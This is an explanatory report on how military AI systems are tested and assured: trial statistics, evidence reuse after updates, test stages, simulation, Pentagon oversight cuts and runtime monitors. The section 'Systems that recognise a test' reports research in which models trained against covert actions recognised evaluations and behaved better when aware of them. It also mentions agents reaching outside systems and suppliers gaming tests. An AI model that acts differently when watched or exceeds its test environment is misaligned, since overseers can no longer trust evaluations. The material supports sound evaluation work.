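Independence means that a failure in one trial does not make a failure in the next more likely. Video frames are far from independent. If 299 smoky images come from 30 drone passes with about ten nearly identical frames each, the tester has closer to 30 trials than 299, and 30 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 9.5 percent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call the assumption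 that successive decisions by a car's software are independent "only approximate, at best". According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even very slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

The sample must also be representative within each condition. "Smoke" includes both thin haze and the smoke from burning oil, and a tester who photographs only haze learns little about how the system performs in oil smoke. The requirement to test a fixed version is harder to meet when an agent has memory, because the agent changes during the trials. Testers can reset it after each trial, but then they learn only how it behaves with an empty memory.

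Reliably judging whether a system acted correctly is often the most expensive part of testing it. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The same difficulty arises when a commander rejects a recommended strike and nobody later finds out what the targeted truck was carrying. If reviewers miss half of the failures, 299 trials with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above 2 percent.

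A verdict should also record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Such a log would count mistaking a bus for a tank the same as mistaking a tank for a bus, although only the first error may direct a weapon at civilians.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

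The number of trials needed to observe a failure grows in proportion to the failure's rarity, and for very rare failures, running them all is impossible. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates this for software such as aircraft control programs. If the requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

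Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one repair and 0.08 percent after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

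The other way is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the answer most of the programs give. If three programs each independently fail on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers gave a million inputs to 27 separately written programs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An army therefore cannot multiply the failure rates of three separately trained recognisers to claim a tiny rate for the group, unless it can show that their mistakes are independent.

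Systems that respond rarely in use but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli estimate that a program that has to respond only once a day, and takes a tenth of a second per test, could meet the aircraft requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. The exception may not cover an agent that makes a few recommendations a day, because somebody has to decide whether each recommendation was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the program.

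*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that they were 20 percent safer than human drivers would take the same fleet about 500 years and 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or two months.

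Testing can therefore settle whether a system makes common mistakes. If a recogniser is wrong on 12 percent of smoky images, a few dozen trials with such images will expose the problem. Rare disasters can require too many trials to rule out, and in war this may be true even of disasters that are not extremely rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that Patriot would shoot down friendly aircraft less often than in 2003, when it shot down one per 20,000 flights, the Army would have needed about 60,000 flights without a shootdown, far more than the coalition flew in that war.

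Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need methods besides test driving, such as simulation and focused tests of components, and that regulators should write rules designed to change as evidence comes in.

### Keeping some of the old evidence

Requiring 71,760 trials a year is too pessimistic because it treats the old test record as worthless after each update. Two versions of a recogniser may share most of their training data, and they usually agree on easy cases. Discarding the old record also loses the failures in it, and a force that no longer knows how version A performed in smoke may not think to test version B in smoke. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the common "all-or-nothing" practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it.

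A simple compromise is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of 20 percent, 2,995 failure-free trials of the old version count as 599. The tester then needs 2,396 new trials to reach the 2,995 required for a claim of 0.1 percent.

The next table shows this rule applied to the example with twenty conditions and twelve versions. The first version gets 299 trials in each condition. After every update, the testers carry over the accumulated evidence at the stated weight and run enough new trials to bring the weighted total in each condition back to 299.

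| Weight of earlier evidence | New trials per condition after each update | Total for twelve versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | 71,760 |
| 20% | 240 | 58,780 |
| 50% | 150 | 38,980 |
| 80% | 60 | 19,180 |
| 100% | 0 | 5,980 |

A 20 percent weight saves less than a fifth of the trials, because the discount applies again with every update and old evidence soon counts for little. An 80 percent weight saves almost three quarters. A programme manager under pressure to deliver monthly updates therefore has a strong incentive to argue for a high weight.

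Even a low weight can be dangerous when the old record is long. The 599 discounted trials are twice the 299 needed for a claim of 1 percent. An official who applied the rule mechanically could approve the new version for that claim before anyone had run it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a more careful way to combine old and new evidence. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. This assignment is called the prior, and the assessor updates it with the test results. But a complete prior is hard to justify, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

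In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs he or she can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement. The assessor calculates which one leads to the least favourable conclusion and claims no more than that.

Suppose the assessor has a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most a target ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding limit *f*. In the worst case, as Zhao and colleagues prove, a good system only just meets the target and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor can claim the limit with confidence

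C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − f)ⁿ].

Suppose the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence that the system meets the target needs 830 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it meets the limit, compared with 2,995 by the simpler formula. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 5,710. Good earlier evidence can therefore save most of the testing, but an assessor who doubts the system from the start needs more trials than the simpler formula gives.

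For an update, the assessor needs a further belief, namely the confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues take a self-driving car whose version A has covered 69 million miles without a death, which in their example is just enough to claim that it is as safe as a human driver. They then calculate how far version B must drive without a death to support the same claim:

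| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles B must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80 percent confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even though A's record counts in B's favour. The comparison is slightly uneven because the assessor started with strong evidence about A's design but has only the belief that B is probably no worse. If equally strong evidence exists for B's design, the assessor should use it directly.

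More evidence about A can even make it harder to show that B is safe. A's growing perfect record could mean that both versions are very safe, or that A is extraordinarily safe and B is worse, which the assessor considered possible from the beginning. A long enough record makes the assessor increasingly certain that A is extraordinarily safe, which makes it less plausible that B is no worse. Counting a fixed percentage of old trials misses this effect.

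The benefit of old evidence can also level off. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven through winter without a failure and must now drive in summer. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the justified confidence rises from 84.4 percent with no winter record to about 89.9 percent with 1,000 winter scenarios. A longer winter record adds very little. They keep the software fixed and leave to future work the case where both the software and the surroundings are new, which is the usual situation for a military recogniser.

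Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case prior for predicting a run of future successes differs from the one for putting a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who works out the worst-case prior for one claim and reuses it for the other can be too optimistic.

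### Where the weight comes from

All these methods need a number that the test results do not supply, such as a 20 percent discount or 90 percent confidence that a change does no harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify their 90 percent by noting that difficult scenarios, such as rain in the dark, make up 14 percent of winter driving but only 9 percent of summer driving. This argument is reasonable for a car. For Kuntz's winter-trained recogniser, however, better weather would bring leaves and camouflage, and it would give a high weight to evidence that had just lost most of its value. An enemy who looks for the system's weaknesses makes it even harder to argue that the new conditions are no worse.

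The obvious evidence about a new version is how earlier updates turned out. The average score fell in two of the eight comparisons of successive language models by Xu and Wu and by Cacioli. Eight comparisons on tests chosen partly for their difficulty are a weak basis for any estimate, but they do not support 99 percent confidence that the next update will be no worse. A steady average can also hide negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

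Engineers can sometimes use the design to justify giving old tests a high weight. If they change the fuel gauge in a missile's hand-written software and can show that the guidance code does not use it, the old guidance tests remain good evidence. Retraining a recogniser can change all its parameters at once, and engineers cannot identify the part that handles smoke and show that it stayed the same. The weight is an estimate of how similarly two versions behave, so it has the same design uncertainty as the failure rate it helps estimate.

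Testers can at least measure the similarity by running both versions on the same recent images. They do not need to know the right answers, and people need to examine only the images that the two versions label differently. Where the labels match, the new version is wrong only if the old one was too. In the invented example, the versions would disagree on at least 36 of 900 smoky images on average, so a few dozen expert judgments might be enough to reveal B's weakness. The comparison will not find errors that both versions make, and it is harder to apply to an agent, whose answers vary even without an update.

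## What testing before fielding can establish

Comparing two versions on the same images tests only the model. In service, a camera supplies the images, a data link carries the labels, and an operator who may be tired reads them on a screen, so the system can fail even when the model's labels are correct. The US Defense Department therefore tests systems with learned components in four stages, and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has written a framework for each. The table applies the definitions in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) to the vehicle recogniser.

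| Stage | What goes in | What testers measure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Labelled images | How often the labels are right, and in which conditions | This version labels images like these correctly about this often |
| Systems integration | The model on its real hardware, with its sensors and data links | Whether labels arrive on time, securely and attached to the right vehicle | The parts work together over the connections tested |
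| Human systems integration | The assembled system and its operators | Quality and speed of decisions, workload, how often operators catch a wrong label | Operators like these decide better with the system than without it |
| Operational test | A unit on a representative mission, with other people playing the enemy | Whether the unit completes its mission, and what goes wrong | This unit could carry out this mission with this version against this opponent |

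### The model alone

Testers need images that the developers have not used. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI operationally, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers fit the model to a training set, adjust its settings with a validation set, and share a test set with the testers so that both evaluate the model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see, which has to include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. For a recogniser trained on winter exercises, the unfamiliar images could include pictures taken in spring, if the testers think to include them.

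The independent set has to stay secret because developers can fit a model to a test without meaning to. Suppose they build fifty versions that are each right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently. On a shared set of 1,000 images, the best of the fifty will score about 92 percent by luck. If the developers submit that version, it will probably score about 90 percent on images they have not seen.

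Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a "tank" label is correct. The manual also lists precision, the share of "tank" labels that are right, and recall, the share of real tanks that the model finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show tanks, and the recogniser labels 60 images as tanks, 45 of them correctly. It has wrongly labelled 15 images as tanks and missed 5 real ones, so its accuracy is 98 percent. Its recall is 90 percent, but its precision is only 75 percent, so a weapon that fired at everything labelled a tank would fire at something else one time in four.

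Precision also depends on how common tanks are. If only 5 vehicles in 1,000 are tanks, the same recogniser will find four or five of them and mislabel about 16 other vehicles as tanks, so its precision falls to about 22 percent. If a force measures precision on a test set full of tanks and then uses the recogniser in a town full of delivery vans, it will trust the labels far too much, even if the model works exactly as it did in the test.

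### Adding hardware and operators

A model that passed laboratory tests may be too large for a drone's processor, so engineers compress it or convert it to another format. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of these changes. A compressed model is a new version and may label some images differently from the original.

A delay can also make a correct label wrong. If a label arrives half a second late and the vehicle is driving at 54 kilometres an hour, the marker on the screen will be 7.5 metres behind the vehicle, possibly on the bus that follows. Integration tests can expose such faults, but only in the connections that the testers used. If a partner nation's system later joins the network, someone has to test the new connection.

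Once the hardware works, testers try it with operators. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants tests to show whether people and AI together do better "than either humans or AI alone". That takes separate trials of the operators, the AI, and the two together. Suppose operators classify 88 percent of vehicles correctly by themselves, the recogniser manages 94 percent, and the two together reach 92 percent. The combination beats unaided operators but does worse than the recogniser alone, so operators must have overruled correct labels more often than they fixed wrong ones. The operators may still be worth keeping if the errors they corrected would have led to civilian deaths, so testers have to record which mistakes were made in each set of trials.

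Tests tend to overstate how well operators catch wrong labels. Testers can measure this only when wrong labels occur, so if the recogniser rarely makes mistakes, they have to plant some. An operator who sees one wrong label in every twenty during a test will stay alert, but may stop checking after a week in service, where perhaps one in a thousand is wrong. The US Army's Patriot crews had also done well in their drills, which did not teach them to question the system.

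Operators' experience with an old version of a system can mislead them about a new one, so testers need to involve them again after an update. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on using AI in defence, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), requires projects to involve users in testing after retraining as well as during the original development.

### The limits of a realistic exercise

An operational test is the closest testers come to war, but it is expensive and gives them few trials. Colleagues also play the enemy, and they know only what their own service knows about it. If they never think of attacking in dust, the unit will pass without anyone having seen how the recogniser performs in dust.

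In its guidance *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence states that realistic live testing of highly integrated, adaptive systems within the UK is neither practical nor affordable. Satellites can watch the ranges, wartime jamming and radio traffic are hard to reproduce there, and testing many connected systems live would cost too much to do routinely. The ministry wants to combine simulation and range tests with data from exercises and operations. Data from operations would be the most realistic, but they become available only after a system is fielded.

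The American manual does not yet cover the operational testing of agents built on language models, because these are generative AI. It applies mainly to models trained on labelled examples, like the vehicle recogniser, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, published two months later, describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

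### Covering every pair of conditions

Ten factors with four values each give more than a million combinations. Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on only two or three factors, so testers choose a small number of runs in which every pair of values, or every triple, occurs at least once.

With three factors that have two values each, there are eight combinations, and four runs are enough to cover every pair:

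| Run | Air | Camera | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Old | Uncovered |
| 2 | Clear | New | Under a net |
| 3 | Smoke | Old | Under a net |
| 4 | Smoke | New | Uncovered |

Smoke occurs with both cameras, and each camera photographs vehicles with and without a net. There are twelve such pairs of values. Each run contains three of them, so any design needs at least four runs to cover them all.

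The saving in runs grows with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have 720 pairs of values, and a standard construction covers them all in 32 runs or fewer. Covering every triple of values takes at least 64 runs.

If the recogniser failed only when smoke, the new camera and a net coincided, it would pass all four runs, because none of them contains that combination. Testers would have to try all eight combinations to be sure of finding such a fault. They also need many images for each row of the table, because a recogniser that mislabels 12 percent of smoky images still has an 88 percent chance of labelling any one of them correctly. The manual describes combinatorial testing as "pseudo-exhaustive", which is fair for the factors and values on the testers' list, but the method does not cover anything they left out.

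### Looking for the worst case

Testers also use designed experiments to predict how a system will perform between the conditions they tried. This works when performance changes smoothly. The performance of physical systems sometimes changes abruptly, but engineers usually know where. The guidebook's examples are aircraft, whose behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and voice links, which become hard to use when the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. No theory predicts where a recogniser's performance will change abruptly, and those points may be scattered among ordinary conditions. The guidebook therefore warns that designed experiments tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is, and recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately.

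Testers search for the worst cases in several ways. Adversarial testing looks for inputs on which a system fails. A program can automate this search, using the result of each trial to choose the next so that it spends more time near weak points. Stress testing puts the whole system under heavy load or removes something it normally relies on, such as part of its network. Fuzz testing feeds software random and unexpected inputs.

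Adversarial searches are good at showing that a failure exists but not how often it will occur, because testers deliberately look for it. Ten failures in 1,000 adversarial trials do not imply a 1 percent failure rate in service, where conditions might be easier or an enemy might search for longer. A search that finds nothing may simply have been too short. Before relying on that result, an official needs to know how many trials the testers ran, what they were allowed to change and whether they could find faults planted for them.

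Formal methods can sometimes replace the search for errors with a proof that limits them. For example, they can prove that no change in brightness of up to 5 percent will alter the label a trained model gives to a particular image of a vehicle. The proof covers every such change, including ones nobody tested, but it does not cover other images or a vehicle under a net.

### Repeating runs

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so testers have to decide whether to repeat old scenarios or write new ones. Let *m* be the number of scenarios and *r* the number of runs of each. Let *B* be the variance in success rates between scenarios and *W* the average variance between runs of the same scenario. The variance of the average score is then

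B/m + W/(mr).

More runs of each scenario reduce only the second term. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time in half of all scenarios and 30 percent of the time in the other half, which makes *B* 0.09 and *W* 0.15. Its true average is 60 percent. The typical error in measuring this, the square root of the variance, depends on how testers use their runs:

| Test | Total runs | Typical error in the average score |
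|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, one run each | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 scenarios, ten runs each | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 500 scenarios, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points |

For an official who wants to know an agent's average performance, 500 test runs are more informative if each uses a new scenario. Testers need to repeat scenarios to find out which ones the agent handles reliably, and this matters more than the average to a commander who is about to use the agent for one particular task.

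Testers need to repeat flights even with a frozen recogniser. It labels identical images identically, but no two passes of a drone over a range produce identical images. The guidebook notes that very small differences in input can change a model's output sharply, so testers may be unable to reproduce a failure even after returning every vehicle to its place. They also need to store the images the recogniser received, because those are the only exact record of the test.

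### Simulation and the validation problem

A simulator can run thousands of battles overnight and test a recogniser in conditions too dangerous to stage. The manual asks test organisations to combine live trials with "virtual" ones, where real people operate simulated equipment, and "constructive" ones, where the people are simulated too. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular system, such as a single drone, that engineers regularly update with data from the real one.

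Before anyone relies on a simulation, the department requires verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation checks that it matches the real world closely enough for a stated use. In accreditation, an official accepts it for that use.

A simulation is hardest to validate in the conditions where it would be most useful. If an army can photograph vehicles in burning oil smoke, it can compare the photographs with simulated smoke, but it could also test the recogniser directly on the photographs. It needs the simulation for conditions it cannot photograph, and for those it has no real images to compare with the simulated ones. Engineers can reduce the uncertainty by validating the simulation in similar conditions, or by measuring in a laboratory how oil smoke scatters light, but they still have to assume that the simulation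 is accurate outside the conditions they have data for.

Testers can run the real learned model inside a simulation, so their uncertainty is about the simulated inputs. A simulated image can look perfect to a person and still differ from a photograph in some texture that the recogniser relies on. Equal error rates on simulated images and photographs would not rule this out. Suppose testers photograph 100 smoky scenes and simulate the same 100, and the recogniser mislabels 12 of the photographs and 12 of the simulated images. If only two scenes are mislabelled in both sets, the simulation gives the right number of errors but is a poor guide to which scenes cause them. A retrained version may rely on different textures, so testers should repeat the comparison after an update.

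Errors in a simulator are more serious when testers use it to search for worst cases. According to the guidebook, the automated tools for such searches all assume an accredited simulated environment. A program that looks for inputs on which the model fails may instead find errors in the simulation, and engineers may then spend weeks repairing faults that would never occur on a battlefield. Testers can check a sample of the failures on a test range.

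The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, has nevertheless recommended that the Defense Department include digital twins and repeated rounds of testing in its test policy. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly accepted five and rejected one. Simulation is the only affordable way to run most of the trials an agent needs. The validation problem is a reason to report simulated and live results separately, so officials can see how much of a claim depends on the simulator.

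### Who says what the right plan was?

Software engineers call a tester's source of right answers a "test oracle". Staff on a range have one when they test whether a system can identify a tank, because they placed the vehicles themselves. For a plan, there is often no test oracle. If an agent recommends sending a brigade over the northern bridge, one experienced planner may agree while another prefers the southern bridge, and neither is necessarily wrong.

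Testers can ask experts to judge the plans, but they should first measure how well the experts agree. Suppose two officers each approve 70 percent of a set of plans and agree on 80 percent of them. If each had approved 70 percent at random, they would be expected to agree on 58 percent. Their actual agreement is 22 percentage points above chance, about half of the 42 points possible. If one officer approves 80 percent of an agent's plans, the other might approve a very different share.

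Testers can also play the plan out in a wargame and see who wins. The result then depends on the game's assumptions instead of the officers' opinions. A good plan can lose through bad luck, so testers have to play it many times against opponents who react sensibly. Real operations provide even less evidence, because a commander carries out one plan and never learns what the others would have achieved.

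Software can check the properties of a plan that have clear right answers, such as whether fuel arrives before the brigade leaves, whether any target is on the list of protected sites and whether every intelligence report the agent cites exists. These checks eliminate invalid plans, but they cannot distinguish a good valid plan from a bad one.

Testers can also look for inconsistency without knowing the right answer. They can change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the intelligence reports, and see whether the recommendation changes. In differential testing, they give the same task to several similar systems and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one may be faulty. For planning tasks, differential testing gives a false alarm whenever the systems produce different plans that are all good.

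Someone therefore has to decide what counts as good work before testing starts. Scoring agents on how many options they produce per minute would favour a different agent from scoring them on how many options a lawyer later accepts. Engineers can measure either, but choosing between them is a military and legal judgment, and a supplier that makes it will have set the standard for judging its own product.

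### Systems that recognise a test

Test results predict behaviour in service only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published evidence that this condition can fail. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as withholding relevant information from a user. Across the tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Making them more aware of this reduced their covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

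The researchers detected awareness mainly from what the models wrote, which may leave out what determined their behaviour. The situations were artificial, and newer models have since replaced both models tested. The study also did not involve a military system, so it does not show how often a planning agent would behave differently in an exercise.

Exercises would give an agent plenty of clues that it is being tested. They use invented countries and tidy databases, and the war starts at a scheduled time. Testers can reduce these clues by building scenarios from recorded operational data. They can also run the same scenario with and without the obvious clues, then compare the agent's behaviour in both runs with logs from service. A difference would not prove deception, because the agent may have learned only that people reward caution in situations that look like tests.

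Conventional software can also recognise tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers later found the routine in the cars' software, but a learned component that recognises tests may contain no such routine to find.

A test environment for agents must also prevent them from reaching outside systems. An agent that reaches one during a test may do real damage, and its results no longer apply to the conditions the testers meant to create.

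### What official guidance asks for

JSP 936 requires a British project to define the context in which a learned component will operate and to limit the component to it, for example by area, time or function. The project must then show that the component performs well enough there, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It must also show that the component responds appropriately to inputs that are outside its intended design but could reasonably be expected. For instance, a recogniser trained on military vehicles would have to respond sensibly to an image of a combine harvester.

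Where an AI system replaces or supports people or older software, the policy says it may be appropriate to show that performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the existing standard. This is sensible, because soldiers are not expected to be perfect either. However, if performance is averaged, a recogniser could pass by doing better on trucks even though it does worse on school buses. A project can avoid this by also setting a maximum rate for each kind of error that could kill civilians.

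British and American officials both want testers to do more than approve or reject a finished system. The American guidebook calls for testers to join a project from the beginning, and the British guidance of January 2026 describes "a shift from testing performance to coaching it". Early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, particularly in systems that the ministry expects may need updates within minutes or hours. But testers who coach developers want the system to pass, and anything they tell the developers about the test makes it less independent. Applying the American manual's rule about withholding data could allow both coaching and independent testing, with one set of images for coaching and another that the developers never see.

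The UK has also begun to provide shared tools. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre with templates for model cards and system cards. Model cards record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and system cards do the same for the system around it. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*, the centre's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026 and lets suppliers test and demonstrate their models on defence tasks. If suppliers can try the same tasks repeatedly, the best scores will partly reflect luck, as with the fifty versions of the recogniser.

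### Who is left to do the testing

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) advised the US Air Force to put one general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, with the authority to change how the service did it. In 2025 the Defense Department sharply reduced its central office for operational testing. This office sets policy, oversees major programmes and reports on them to Congress, while the armed services run the tests with their own teams.

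In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision dangerous and asked how it was efficient to gut the office that checks whether equipment is safe.

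Reports of the size of the cut differ because they use different starting totals. The office had 94 staff, so a reduction to 46 is a cut of about half. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) cites GAO's audit for the 126 civilian posts the office was authorised to fill. A reduction from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76 percent. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

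GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess than before, some in fields they did not know. The office's list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because tests had finished or programmes had merged or ended. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. The department also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space.

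GAO did not report any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault the office should have caught. Its evidence of harm comes largely from interviews with staff, who had reason to dislike the cuts, but the staffing figures also suggest that oversight became less thorough. Faults that testers miss may take years to appear, so one year without a known case is weak evidence that the cuts did no damage.

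Outsiders can now check less of this work. In 2026 the office removed all its reports, including old ones, from its public website and limited access to people with a department identity card. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics saw that reasoning as part of an effort to reduce oversight. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, said that without the reports Congress has much less information for deciding how to buy some of these weapons. The official's concern is plausible, since many harmless details can reveal a weakness when combined, but it better supports removing those details than withholding every report. The newspaper also notes that the law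 requires the office to publish its annual reports online.

A separate office, which has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The department hopes to automate some of the testing. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that can put any supplier's model through the same tests and score the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that the harness should work on classified and isolated networks, simulate poor communications and run adversarial tests automatically. It should also assess new models as they arrive and let experts compare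 people alone, AI alone and the two together. Companies had less than two weeks to respond. The request included methods for choosing tasks, writing scoring criteria and preventing suppliers from gaming the tests, so the department was asking industry to help with the oracle problem as well as the software.

The request describes a tool the department wanted but did not yet have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the department's contracts with four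 AI companies seemed to allow.

A harness could ease that problem for the model stage, where a computer can repeat thousands of stored tasks overnight whenever a supplier releases a new version. It would help less with the exercises in which soldiers use the system, because these take as long as before and need people to plan and judge them. If the department insists on deploying new models within 30 days, it will be tempted to rely mostly on the tests that can be finished in that time.

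## Limits enforced while the system is operating

A force that cannot finish testing a new version before fielding it can still limit what that version can do. In runtime assurance, a separate, simpler mechanism monitors the system as it operates and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. This approach does not depend on machine learning, and its best record is in an aircraft system that overrides human pilots.

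### A controller, a monitor and a backup

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the basic design. It works in a loop that repeats many times a minute:

1. The primary controller, which may be a learned component or a person, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to and checks whether a backup controller could still keep the system within its limits from there.
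3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup acts instead.
4. The backup keeps control until a stated condition holds, for example that an aircraft is clear of the ground.

A monitor that reacted only once the system broke a limit would be too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that respect the limit now from safe states, from which the backup can go on respecting it indefinitely. Let *x* be the current state, *u* the proposed action, F(x, u) the state that follows and S the set of safe states. The switching rule is

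carry out *u* if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise carry out the backup action.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at *v* metres per second, and the backup is a pull-up that accelerates it upwards at *a* metres per second squared. The aircraft loses another v²/(2a) metres before it stops descending. With a buffer of *b* metres, a height *h* is safe if

h − v²/(2a) ≥ b.

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, with an upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, loses 250 metres before it levels out, so with a 50-metre buffer it needs 300 metres of altitude. If the monitor checks every half second, the aircraft can descend another 50 metres between checks. At 400 metres, the monitor lets the controller keep descending because 350 metres will remain. At 340 metres, continuing would leave only 290, so the backup pulls up and the aircraft levels out at 90 metres. Doubling the descent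 rate raises the height lost in the pull-up from 250 to 1,000 metres, so a fixed minimum altitude is a poor substitute for this calculation.

The same reasoning applies to the distance between aircraft. In another example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart. A wingman slightly more than 30 metres away meets this limit but is not safe if it is closing too fast to turn away in time.

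### Why the guarantee survives an update

Suppose the aircraft starts in a safe state. If the monitor accepts the proposed action, the next state is safe because the monitor has checked it. If the monitor rejects the action, the next state is safe because the backup, by definition, keeps a safe state safe. The same holds at every later step, so the aircraft never leaves S. The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chose its action, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup is simple enough to verify because it only has to maintain or recover safety.

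*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), shows that the guarantee requires a monitor the controller cannot bypass, that everything the monitor would admit is safe, and that engineers have certified the backup. The chance of breaking the limit is then at most the sum of the monitor's chances of error at each check, plus the remaining risk in the backup. This bound holds for any controller, even one that an adversary swaps in during operation. But the sum can grow large, reaching 0.7 percent in an hour for a monitor that checks twice a second with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time.

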